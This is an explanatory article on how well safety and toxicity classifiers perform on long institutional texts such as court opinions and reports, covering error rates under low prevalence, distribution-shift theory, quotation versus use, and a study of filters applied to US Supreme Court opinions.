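# How reliable safety classifiers are on long institutional documents

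## Safety classifiers and how institutional documents differ from their training data

A safety classifier is a model or rule that scores text for harmful content, such as insults, threats or instructions for a crime, so that the text can be filtered, blocked or flagged. Publishers and social platforms have long used these tools to moderate comments. AI developers now also use them to clean training data for language models and to check chatbots' inputs and outputs. In these newer uses, the classifiers also score institutional documents, which are formal texts such as court opinions, company filings and government reports. The widely used classifiers were trained mainly on online comments, chat prompts and web pages, and few researchers have measured how well they work on institutional documents.

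### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier takes a piece of text and usually returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. Some tools return a separate score for each kind of harm. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reduced these scores to one by taking the highest.

The user of a classifier sets a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. Small changes in the threshold can greatly change how much text is removed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran Perspective, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, over C4, a large corpus of web pages. Removing everything that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the documents, while a threshold of 0.1 left 57% and 0.05 left 22%. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, so even at the 0.2 threshold, most of the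 pages removed were probably harmless by Perspective's own scores.

Two kinds of error are possible, and a table of counts keeps them apart. Suppose that a classifier with a fixed threshold runs over 100,000 documents, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 900 | 89,100 | 90,000 |
| Total | 9,900 | 90,100 | 100,000 |

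Prevalence is the share of texts in the collection that are harmful, here 10%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 900 of 90,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 9,000 of 9,900, or about 91%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

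Recall and the false positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so neither depends directly on the number of harmful documents. Precision combines the rows, so it does depend on that number, as does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which many papers report as their headline result.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can rank texts in a sensible order and still be badly calibrated. Published accounts conflict on whether Perspective is calibrated. Welbl and colleagues describe its scores as calibrated probabilities, so that a text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call the scores uncalibrated and point out that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset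 in which half the texts were toxic. Both descriptions can be right about different collections of texts, because scores that match frequencies on a half-toxic dataset will be far too high on a collection where one text in several hundred is toxic.

### What the classifiers learned from

The simplest safety classifier is a keyword list, which flags any text that contains a listed word and involves no machine learning. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that C4, among other datasets, was filtered this way. The paper also tested several filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The word list associated with C4 removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences that named people, depending on the person's gender and origin, while Perspective removed 0.11% to 0.13%. Two tools with the same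 purpose differed more than tenfold in how much ordinary web text they removed.

A toxicity classifier is a safety classifier for insults, hate and threats, usually trained on online comments. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes the traditional training method, in which people label thousands of examples under a written policy and the model learns from the labelled examples without receiving the policy itself. The model learns whatever features separate harmful from harmless text in those examples. In comment sections, the presence of a swear word probably separates the two fairly well.

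Perspective is the best known of these tools. Jigsaw built it to predict how people in a conversation will perceive a comment, according to *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Its definition of toxicity covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model first trained on an equal mixture of web text and a private corpus of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, mostly from online forums. It processed this text in sequences of at most 512 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. The model then learned to detect toxicity from 38 million human-labelled records of live traffic to the service. The web text may well have included formal prose, but the labelled data came from comments.

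Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as the closing date and rules out direct help with migration. Jigsaw planned to stop taking new requests for access in February. Once the service closes, older results will be impossible to repeat. They were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version of Perspective rescored a standard set of prompts. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which later researchers can use as a fixed point of comparison.

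Detoxify, the most used open alternative, comes from the company Unitary, which trained its models on Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments. Jigsaw had released both datasets for public competitions. Unitary warns on the public page for one of the models, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, that a comment containing swear words or insults will probably score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

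Other classifiers were trained on *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of more than 274,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 minority groups, balanced between toxic and benign. The dataset was designed to cover implicit hate, and further training on it improved existing hate speech classifiers on three datasets of human-written text.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard takes in a list of harm categories with guidelines, followed by a conversation. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score. If the output is "unsafe", it then lists the violated categories. Inan and colleagues collected the opening messages of conversations from an Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model write responses, and asked an in-house team to label the results. This produced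 13,997 prompt-response pairs, about half of them labeled safe.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on 86,759 items. Language models wrote most of these, and only 1,888 prompts came from logs of real conversations. The set deliberately includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, like a question about how to kill a Python process. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an Alibaba model trained on about 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic samples, but these are also prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy.

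OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an exception. The user supplies a written policy along with the text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A court archive could therefore write a policy that allows slurs in quoted testimony. The public test sets that OpenAI reports on come from content moderation and chatbot queries, so they don't show how well the model would apply such a policy to a court judgment. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model working from the policy alone.

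Some developers have built filters for training data. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) argue that older moderation tools suit single sentences but fail on whole web pages. They trained their filter, HarmFormer, on roughly a quarter of a million web pages, which they labelled by prompting the language model GPT-4o. It sorts pages into safe, topical and toxic, where "topical" covers neutral discussion of a harmful subject, such as news reports of violence. Of these training sets, this one is closest in form to institutional documents because it consists of continuous prose from complete pages, though it is still a sample of the web.

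### How the classifiers reach institutional documents

One way institutional documents reach safety classifiers is through the filtering of training corpora, in which developers score a collection before training a language model and drop what the classifier flags. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective was used for Google's models Gopher and Gemini, a small open tool called profanity-check for the Pile corpus, and classifiers trained on hate speech datasets for the Dolma corpus. Such a filter treats a court opinion or a scientific paper in the corpus the same way as a forum thread.

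The other route is screening files that enter or leave deployed AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the usual arrangement, in which an input guard runs before the main model and an output guard runs after it. When a lawyer uploads a judgment and asks for a summary, the input guard may have to score the judgment and the output guard the summary.

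A classifier's mistakes have different consequences when it screens users' files than when it filters training data. A user whose file the system blocks will notice and can complain, but when a filter wrongly drops a document from a training corpus, the model never learns from it. Hartmann and colleagues add that grading the finished model with the same classifier cannot reveal what the filter removed.

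### Four differences from the training text

In 2021 Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, warned that classifiers such as Perspective were operating outside their training domain and intended use, which they described as annotated forum or discussion comments. They studied text generated by language models and did not discuss courts or companies. Average human ratings still largely rose and fell with Perspective's scores, although people disagreed with high scores more often once the researchers had applied strong measures to reduce toxicity.

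Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, which are closer to institutional documents but still short. Perspective's F1 against human judgments of political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. The score must be low partly because incivility and toxicity are different things. Institutional documents differ from comments even more than these tweets do, in four ways that matter for a classifier.

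The first difference is formal or archaic wording. An invented parish record of 1820 might read, "Ordered, that the father of the bastard child do pay two shillings weekly, and surrender his ass." Two ordinary words of the period are now insults, and a classifier trained on comments may well flag the sentence. A classifier could make the opposite error on an invented colonial report stating that "the natives of this district are by temperament unfit to hold property", which is demeaning but contains no rude word. According to audits that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech that relies on background knowledge. Training on a dataset like *ToxiGen* may help, but machine-written sentences from the 2020s are a poor match for nineteenth-century official writing.

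Institutions also quote or report harmful language far more than they use it, a distinction philosophers call use and mention. An employment tribunal might write: "The supervisor called the claimant 'a filthy animal' on three occasions, and we find that this was harassment." The tribunal repeats the insult while condemning it. Unitary's warning about tone and intent applies here, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful. Mendu and colleagues found the problem even with HarmFormer, a filter designed around intent. Most of its false positives were pages that merely reported an incident. Someone also has to decide whether a quoted slur counts as harmful at all, and the answer might differ between a filter for children's reading and one for a legal archive.

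Length causes a more mechanical problem, because a classifier may not read the whole document. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation leaves out. If a 30,000-word inquiry report opened with a title page and reproduced a death threat in an appendix, its score would depend on about 80 words of front matter. HarmFormer takes 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 750 words. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, and the guidelines use up part of that. A larger input window does not fully solve the problem. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that guard models flag fewer harmful passages as the surrounding text grows.

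The usual remedy is to split the document into chunks short enough to score separately, but this has drawbacks too. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge toxicity, and that Perspective and human raters tended to agree more on longer samples. They also noticed that cutting a text mid-word can leave a fragment such as "ass", which wrongly triggers the classifier.

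The last difference is that harmful text is much rarer in real collections than in training sets. Training sets include a lot of it because a model needs examples. About half of Llama Guard's data was unsafe, and ToxiGen is balanced by design. By contrast, Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web corpora are toxic, and an archive of annual company reports could easily contain less. The mix of safe and unsafe examples in training also affects which texts a model labels unsafe. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced set, the resulting model labeled some borderline test samples safe instead of unsafe.

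Suppose that 200 documents in an archive of 100,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.2%, and that the classifier is exactly as good as the one in the table, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 180 of the 200 harmful documents. It also flags 1% of the 99,800 harmless ones, which is 998. Precision is 180 out of 1,178, or about 15%, where at 10% prevalence it was 91%. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f:

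precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This classifier's precision drops below 50% when prevalence falls under about 1.1%. To return to 91% precision in the archive without losing recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%. Common benchmarks are too small to measure a rate that low. XSTest, one of the sets Artificial Analysis used to look for wrongly blocked prompts, has 250 safe prompts. On those prompts, a 1% rate would produce two or three false alarms, and a 0.02% rate would almost certainly produce none.

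The calculation also assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in both collections. That is safe only if harmful filings resemble the harmful texts used to test the classifier, and harmless filings resemble the harmless ones. Old-fashioned wording, quotations and length are all reasons to doubt that they do.

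## What the theory of covariate shift predicts

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later run it on. The theory of distribution shift gives conditions under which a classifier's known error rates still hold on new data, and methods for correcting them when they don't. For safety classifiers run on institutional documents, these methods can in principle correct for a change in how common harmful content is, but they can't correct for a change in what counts as harmful without new labels or more context. Labelled comments probably contain too little relevant text to establish how much the change in wording and subject matters.

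### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a text and y for its correct label, harmful or harmless. P(x) describes how often each kind of text occurs in a collection. P(y) describes how common each label is, so P(harmful) is the prevalence. P(y given x) is the probability that label y is correct for text x. It can fall strictly between 0 and 1 when reasonable people disagree about the text.

*Shift Happens* (2021) takes the usual definitions from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of shift by which of these quantities changes. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y given x) does not. For example, an annual report uses words like "impairment" and "indemnify" far more often than a comment section does, but a death threat is harmful in either place. Under label shift, P(y) changes but the distribution of texts within each class, harmful or harmless, stays the same.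 Letters of objection to a planning authority might read much like online comments, insults included, but with one in 500 abusive instead of one in ten. Under concept shift, P(y given x) changes. The words "you filthy animal" are toxic as a reply to a stranger but may be harmless as evidence in a harassment case.

A move from comments to court opinions probably involves covariate, label and concept shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) explains that all three can occur together when a single unobserved variable influences both the texts and the labels, and its distribution changes. For documents, one such variable is the author's purpose. A judge deciding a case chooses different words from a reader arguing under a news story, has less occasion to abuse anybody, and quotes insults for a different reason. The three kinds of shift are still worth separating because they have different remedies.

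*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) points out that if P(y given x) stays fixed, as it does under covariate shift, the best possible classifier for the training data is also the best possible one for the new data. But real classifiers are worse at some texts than at others, and a new collection may contain more of the texts they are bad at.

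Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured one such weakness on 1.25 million news comments rated by crowd workers. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. A labeller like this can therefore produce more false alarms on a collection that uses "you" more often, even if the collection is no more toxic. Annual reports rarely use the word, while a lawyer cross-examining a witness uses it in nearly every line. The bias did not appear in chatbot dialogues, though, so it may not appear in court transcripts either.

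### Reweighting the training data

If only P(x) has changed, labelled comments can in principle reveal the error rate on court opinions. Let p(x) be the frequency of text x in the labelled data, q(x) its frequency among the target documents, and e(x) the probability that the classifier gets x wrong. The target error is the sum of q(x) × e(x) over all texts. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) leaves it unchanged:

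target error = Σ q(x) × e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the labelled comments, with each comment weighted by q(x)/p(x). Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both collections because neither the classifier nor the correct label for x has changed. Statisticians call q(x)/p(x) the density ratio and the method importance weighting. The method goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) restates the identity for squared error. Developers can use the same weights to retrain a classifier for the new collection.

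An adjustment of this kind worked in one case in Yue and Vance's study. Replies deep in a thread contain about four times as many second-person words as opening comments, and Haiku's false positive rate rose with depth. When Yue and Vance gave every depth the same mix of second-person words as the opening comments, the rise disappeared. The adjustment involved only one countable feature in one corpus.

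Court opinions differ from comments in many features at once, and few comments resemble them. Suppose that 90% of the target text resembles only 1% of 10,000 labelled comments, perhaps the ones that argue about a statute. Each of those 100 comments gets a weight of 0.90/0.01 = 90. The other 9,900 comments stand in for the remaining 10% of the target text, and each gets a weight of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.101. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally stable estimate:

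effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / 810,101 ≈ 123

A measured error rate of 10% would have a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way with 10,000 usable labels, but about 5 points with 123. One wrong label among the 100 legal-looking comments moves the estimate by 0.9 points.

This instability is well known. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), the average squared weight controls the variance of the weighted error, and a larger average means a smaller effective sample. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) adds that the standard guarantees require that average to be finite, and that in practice it often isn't. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the remaining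 theory assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the user knows it exactly. Nobody knows the exact ratio for court opinions and comments.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise, which is to correct only partially by raising the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). Taking square roots in the example above raises the effective sample size from 123 to about 1,677. But the legal-looking comments then get only 23% of the total weight, although they represent 90% of the target text. The best power depends on things the user doesn't know, including how severe the shift is.

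Another option is to describe each text with fewer features, which makes the two collections look more alike. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) shows that this can increase the effective sample size. Discarding features is risky for a safety classifier, however. If the discarded features distinguish a quoted insult from a direct one, texts with different correct labels will look identical, and P(y given x) may differ between the collections.

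All of this assumes that the labelled data contain at least some text of every kind found in the target. A comment dataset contains no 40-page judgments, so p(x) is zero for such a judgment and the ratio is undefined. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the same problem affects concept shift. If a kind of text is missing from the training data, those data do not determine P(y given x) for it, so there is nothing to compare the new labels with.

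Chen and Xia solve this by pairing texts from the two collections so that the total distance between partners is small (with some smoothing), then comparing the labels within each pair. The resulting measure of concept shift is well defined, and users can estimate it from samples. But it requires labels for some target documents, and it depends on how distance is measured. Many distance measures place an insult close to the same insult in quotation marks. Chen and Xia tested the method on enzyme data and images, so its usefulness for text is still unknown.

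### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that the labelling rule stays the same. They prove an upper limit on the target error of any classifier h in a given class, such as all the classifiers that one neural network design can represent:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Here the comments are the source and the court opinions are the target. The source error is the ordinary error rate on comments, which developers already measure.

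Two classifiers from the class may disagree at different rates about comments and about opinions. The divergence d is defined so that ½d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of classifiers in the class. The value of ½d lies between 0 and 1 and can be estimated without labels. The published theorem adds a term to account for estimating d from finite samples.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on comments and error on opinions that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

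The bound follows from combining three inequalities. On opinions, h's error rate is at most the best joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than it is on comments. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on comments is at most the sum of their error rates there.

Ben-David and colleagues also approximate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Court opinions are easy to tell from comments, since a word like "appellant" is almost enough to identify an opinion. If the classifier mislabels 1% of comments and 1% of opinions, half the divergence is at least 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. This procedure measures a simpler divergence, based on single classifiers instead of pairs, but the divergence in the bound is at least as large whenever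 the class includes a classifier that flags nothing. The bound then only guarantees that the error on opinions is below about 98% plus the other two terms, which is uninformative.

A classifier may still work when the theory's upper limit on its error is too high to be useful. For example, it might ignore legal vocabulary and still recognise threats well. Developers can try to reduce the divergence by training the model to represent comments and court opinions alike, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the collection a text comes from may itself be relevant to the label. If the model can't distinguish court opinions from comments, it loses a good clue that an insult in an opinion is evidence.

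The key term is λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on the two collections, and measuring it requires labels from the target collection. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and applied to a new user's, which should work if people generally agree about what spam is. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both collections share one labelling rule and the class contains it. λ can therefore be large either because the labelling rules conflict or because the class is too simple to express a rule that covers both collections, as with a keyword list that cannot represent quotation.

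Suppose, with invented figures, that the same bare insults make up 3% of comments and 2% of chunks from a court archive, and that they are harmful in the comments but harmless in the archive. A classifier must give identical texts the same label. If it flags the insults, it is wrong on 2% of the archive, and if it doesn't, it is wrong on 3% of the comments, so this conflict makes λ at least 2%. Even an error rate that low can mean poor precision, because the bound counts every error equally. If 0.2% of the archive's chunks were harmful and the classifier caught 90% of them, false alarms on 2% of the archive would leave a precision of about 8%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 0.2% on the archive.

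*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that two target problems can have the same training data but require different answers on texts the data don't cover, so no method that learns only from those data can guarantee a low error on both. A legal archive and a children's library with different rules for quoted slurs are one such pair. The book also describes testable learning, a more cautious approach in which the algorithm receives unlabelled target texts and must either produce a classifier with low error or reject the sample.

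### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Label shift has an exact correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a text is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

odds given the text = [P(text given harmful) / P(text given harmless)] × prevalence odds

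Under label shift the fraction in brackets stays the same, because harmful and harmless texts each look as they did before. Only the prevalence odds change, so

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a classifier gives a text a score of 0.9 and is calibrated on a collection with 10% prevalence. The score corresponds to odds of harm of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the prevalence to odds of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so the text multiplies the odds of harm by 9 ÷ 1/9 = 81. In an archive with 0.2% prevalence, the prevalence odds are 0.002/0.998, or about 0.0020. The new odds are 81 × 0.0020 ≈ 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%. In that archive, a text would need a score of about 0.98 to be more likely harmful than not.

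The starting prevalence matters just as much. If the score of 0.9 had been calibrated for a collection in which half the texts were toxic, like the one Jigsaw used to normalise Perspective's scores, the corrected probability would be about 1.8%.

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help find harmful documents that the classifier ranks low. It only helps the user interpret each score and set the threshold.

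The correction also requires the new prevalence, which the owner of an archive usually doesn't know. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it without labels. One starts from the training prevalence, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In their simulations, with a network trained on balanced data, this method estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7%. Errors of this size would be serious for rare harms. If the prevalence were 0.2% and the estimate 2%, the score of 0.9 would be corrected to 62% instead of 14%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to reach the true prevalence only if the classifier is completely calibrated, which is a demanding condition for a classifier applied to a new kind of text.

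The other way works back from the share of documents flagged. With recall r and false positive rate f,

prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the archive of 100,000 documents described earlier, the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.178% of the documents. The formula correctly returns 0.2%. If the false positive rate on the archive is really 1.2% and the user still assumes 1%, the estimate doubles to about 0.4%. If the false positive rate is really 0.8%, the estimate is negative.

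Both methods assume that harmful and harmless texts each look as they did in training. That might hold for the planning letters, but it is hard to believe for court opinions, where almost every harmless text differs from a harmless comment. The 14% figure shows how much prevalence alone can matter, but later measurements of calibration on new kinds of text are a better guide to what the scores mean in practice.

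### Quotation and missing context

Whether quotation causes covariate shift or concept shift depends on how much of the document the classifier sees. Suppose a program cuts a tribunal's decision into chunks, and one chunk contains only the insult that the tribunal is quoting. This is concept shift, because the classifier receives the same string as in an abusive comment but the correct label is different. Reweighting the inputs can't fix this, because the weight depends only on x. It changes how much the string counts in training, but every copy in the training data is still labelled toxic.

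If the chunk also includes the words "the supervisor called the claimant", the input is no longer the same, and one rule might label both texts correctly. Srivastava and colleagues state the general condition, using c for the missing information. The problem becomes ordinary covariate shift if P(y given x and c) is the same in training and in use. In their example, obesity predicts heart disease in the general population but not among former smokers, who are often underweight and at high risk. Recording who has smoked fixes the problem. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs a similar case, in which a model of employment trained in West Virginia does worse in Maryland because the data omit education. Its suggested remedy is to add education to the training data. For a quoted insult, c would be the surrounding sentences, the speaker's identity and the document's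 purpose. Srivastava and colleagues caution that a suitable c may not exist.

A classifier may not use context well even when it has it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists legal disclosures among the situations where people have to quote harmful statements, although its test used online counterspeech. The classifiers received each reply in full, including the part that rejected the hateful claim. Perspective's toxicity score still wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, a model trained on ToxiGen flagged 24%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%, with margins of error between 5 and 10 points. Prompts that explained the difference between use and mention reduced the language models' errors. Official documents mark quotations more consistently than online replies do, which may make the task easier.

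In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) isolated the problem with pairs of template sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Both sentences in a pair contained the same slur, but only one was misogynistic, so a list of slurs couldn't tell them apart. With the slur masked, the best simple classifier, which used short sequences of words and characters, got both sentences right in 82% of pairs. A leading large language model got every pair right. At least for short sentences, a capable model can recover the distinction from the words around the slur.

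They also label "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" as harmless but "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic. A court would report evidence in the way the second sentence does, so a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would flag a witness statement. If the court's archive treats such statements as harmless, its labelling rules conflict with the classifier's training labels, even when the classifier is given the whole sentence.

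Context also affects how people label comments. The crowd workers who rated the Civil Comments dataset saw each comment without the one it replied to. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reports new ratings for 10,000 of these comments, made with the earlier comment shown. Most scores stayed the same, and where they changed, toxicity usually fell. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), a study of tweets, 81% of the changed labels went from toxic to non-toxic. But *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that raters called a larger share of comments toxic when they could see the context. The effect probably depends on the conversations sampled, so showing raters the context would not reliably reduce false alarms.

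Models and people can respond to context in opposite ways. Raters who saw the earlier comment were 3.36 times as likely to judge a reply toxic when it answered a toxic comment as when it answered a non-toxic one. Without the earlier comment, the ratio was 2.48. Yue and Vance found that showing the earlier comment lowered this ratio for every language model they tested. Haiku's ratings also falsely showed toxicity rising with thread depth, and showing it the earlier comment made that rise somewhat steeper.

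Sometimes the text does not contain the information needed to classify it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, where the right label depends on who is speaking. None of the eight agreed reliably with raters from those communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Court opinions have an advantage here because they usually identify who spoke the words and to whom.

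Giving a classifier enough of a court judgment could therefore turn much of the concept shift caused by quotation into covariate shift. That shift would still be hard to correct, because comment datasets contain few examples of formal quotation to learn from or reweight. Some disagreements would also remain however much context the classifier had, such as whether a racist law quoted in a Supreme Court opinion counts as toxic.

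### An experiment with known shifts

In *Available Guardrails* (September 2026), Priye, Wang and colleagues compared repairs for label shift and for a change in P(y given x). They studied selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. They chose thresholds to certify a precision of at least 90%. The inputs were short chatbot queries, some outside the topics the system was built for.

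When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of the traffic, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact prevalences brought it back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. With estimated weights, the system answered 68.7% of queries, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

The experiment changed P(y given x) by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors, without changing the queries. The density ratio was therefore 1 for every query, so reweighting could not correct for the change. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, the procedure could not certify any threshold, and the system abstained on every query. A monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic was slow to detect smaller changes. It detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

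These percentages come from brief queries and simulated changes, so they won't carry over to court opinions. But people would still have to read the documents on which the classifier abstains. At 45.5% coverage, that would be 54,500 documents in an archive of 100,000.

Priye and colleagues also calculated how many labelled examples a certificate requires. If the true precision is 95%, a user needs 179 labelled examples above the threshold for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision. That is already more than the effective sample of 123 in the reweighting example. If the true precision is 91% and the user wants separate certificates for 50 categories, each category requires 13,407 labelled examples.

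## Court opinions: four toxicity filters on the US Supreme Court

Courts often quote harmful language to rule on it, so their opinions are a good place to look for the errors that the theory predicts. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) ran four toxicity classifiers on US Supreme Court opinions. The classifiers agreed poorly on which sentences were toxic, and they flagged an unusually large share of sentences in civil rights cases from the years when the Court was dismantling segregation. The main weakness is that nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the study can't measure the classifiers' recall or false positive rates.

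The Pile of Law is about 256GB of mostly American legal and administrative text that Henderson and colleagues assembled at Stanford to train language models. It holds roughly 10 million documents from 35 sources, including court opinions, lawyers' briefs, contracts, statutes, transcripts of congressional hearings and posts from two Reddit forums about the law. Henderson and colleagues used profanity-check, one of the four classifiers in their test, to remove Reddit posts that contained swearing. They left the court text unfiltered, partly so other researchers could use it to study filters.

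The other three classifiers were Perspective, Detoxify and a model trained on ToxiGen. Such tools can do very well on the kind of text they were trained on. For example, *NLPGuard* (2024) reports an average AUC of 98.6% for Detoxify's original model on Wikipedia comments. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Henderson and colleagues scored the opinions one sentence at a time and counted a sentence as toxic if its score was above 0.5. That is a low threshold for Perspective. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of German newspaper comments, gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range for research.

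### Agreement between the filters

Two filters that each flag very few sentences will agree on almost everything, because both leave most sentences alone. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of sentences on which the filters would agree if each flagged its usual number at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two filters each flag 100 of 10,000 sentences and have only 10 in common, they agree on 98.2% of the sentences. Chance alone would give 98.02%, so κ is about 0.09.

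For a sense of scale, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two human annotators whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from the web. The annotators agreed 85% of the time (κ = 0.46). The sentences were harder than average because the sample deliberately included many on which automated systems disagreed.

Henderson and colleagues compared profanity-check with Perspective across ten-year periods. They describe the agreement as very low but rising over time, and conclude that older text is harder for these tools.

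Part of the rise in κ may have nothing to do with the age of the language, because κ also depends on how common offensive sentences are. If two filters with independent errors each catch half of the blatantly offensive sentences and flag 1% of the rest, κ is about 0.16 when 1% of sentences are blatantly offensive and about 0.34 when 5% are, even though the filters are no better. The share of flagged sentences jumped in mid-century civil rights cases, which may have raised κ in the same way.

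Filters also disagree about ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues ran four training-data filters and three guard models on about 308,000 sentences from Common Crawl. The guard models MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a κ of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard's κ was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Three of the four filters agreed only weakly with any guard model, while the fourth, a list of sexual words, had κ values from 0.25 to 0.50 with the guard models.

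*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective's and Detoxify's scores on tweets. This isn't directly comparable with κ, which measures agreement between verdicts, not scores. Henderson and colleagues note that Perspective and Detoxify may also agree better than other pairs on Supreme Court sentences, because they seem to have learned from similar data. Classifiers with similar training may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

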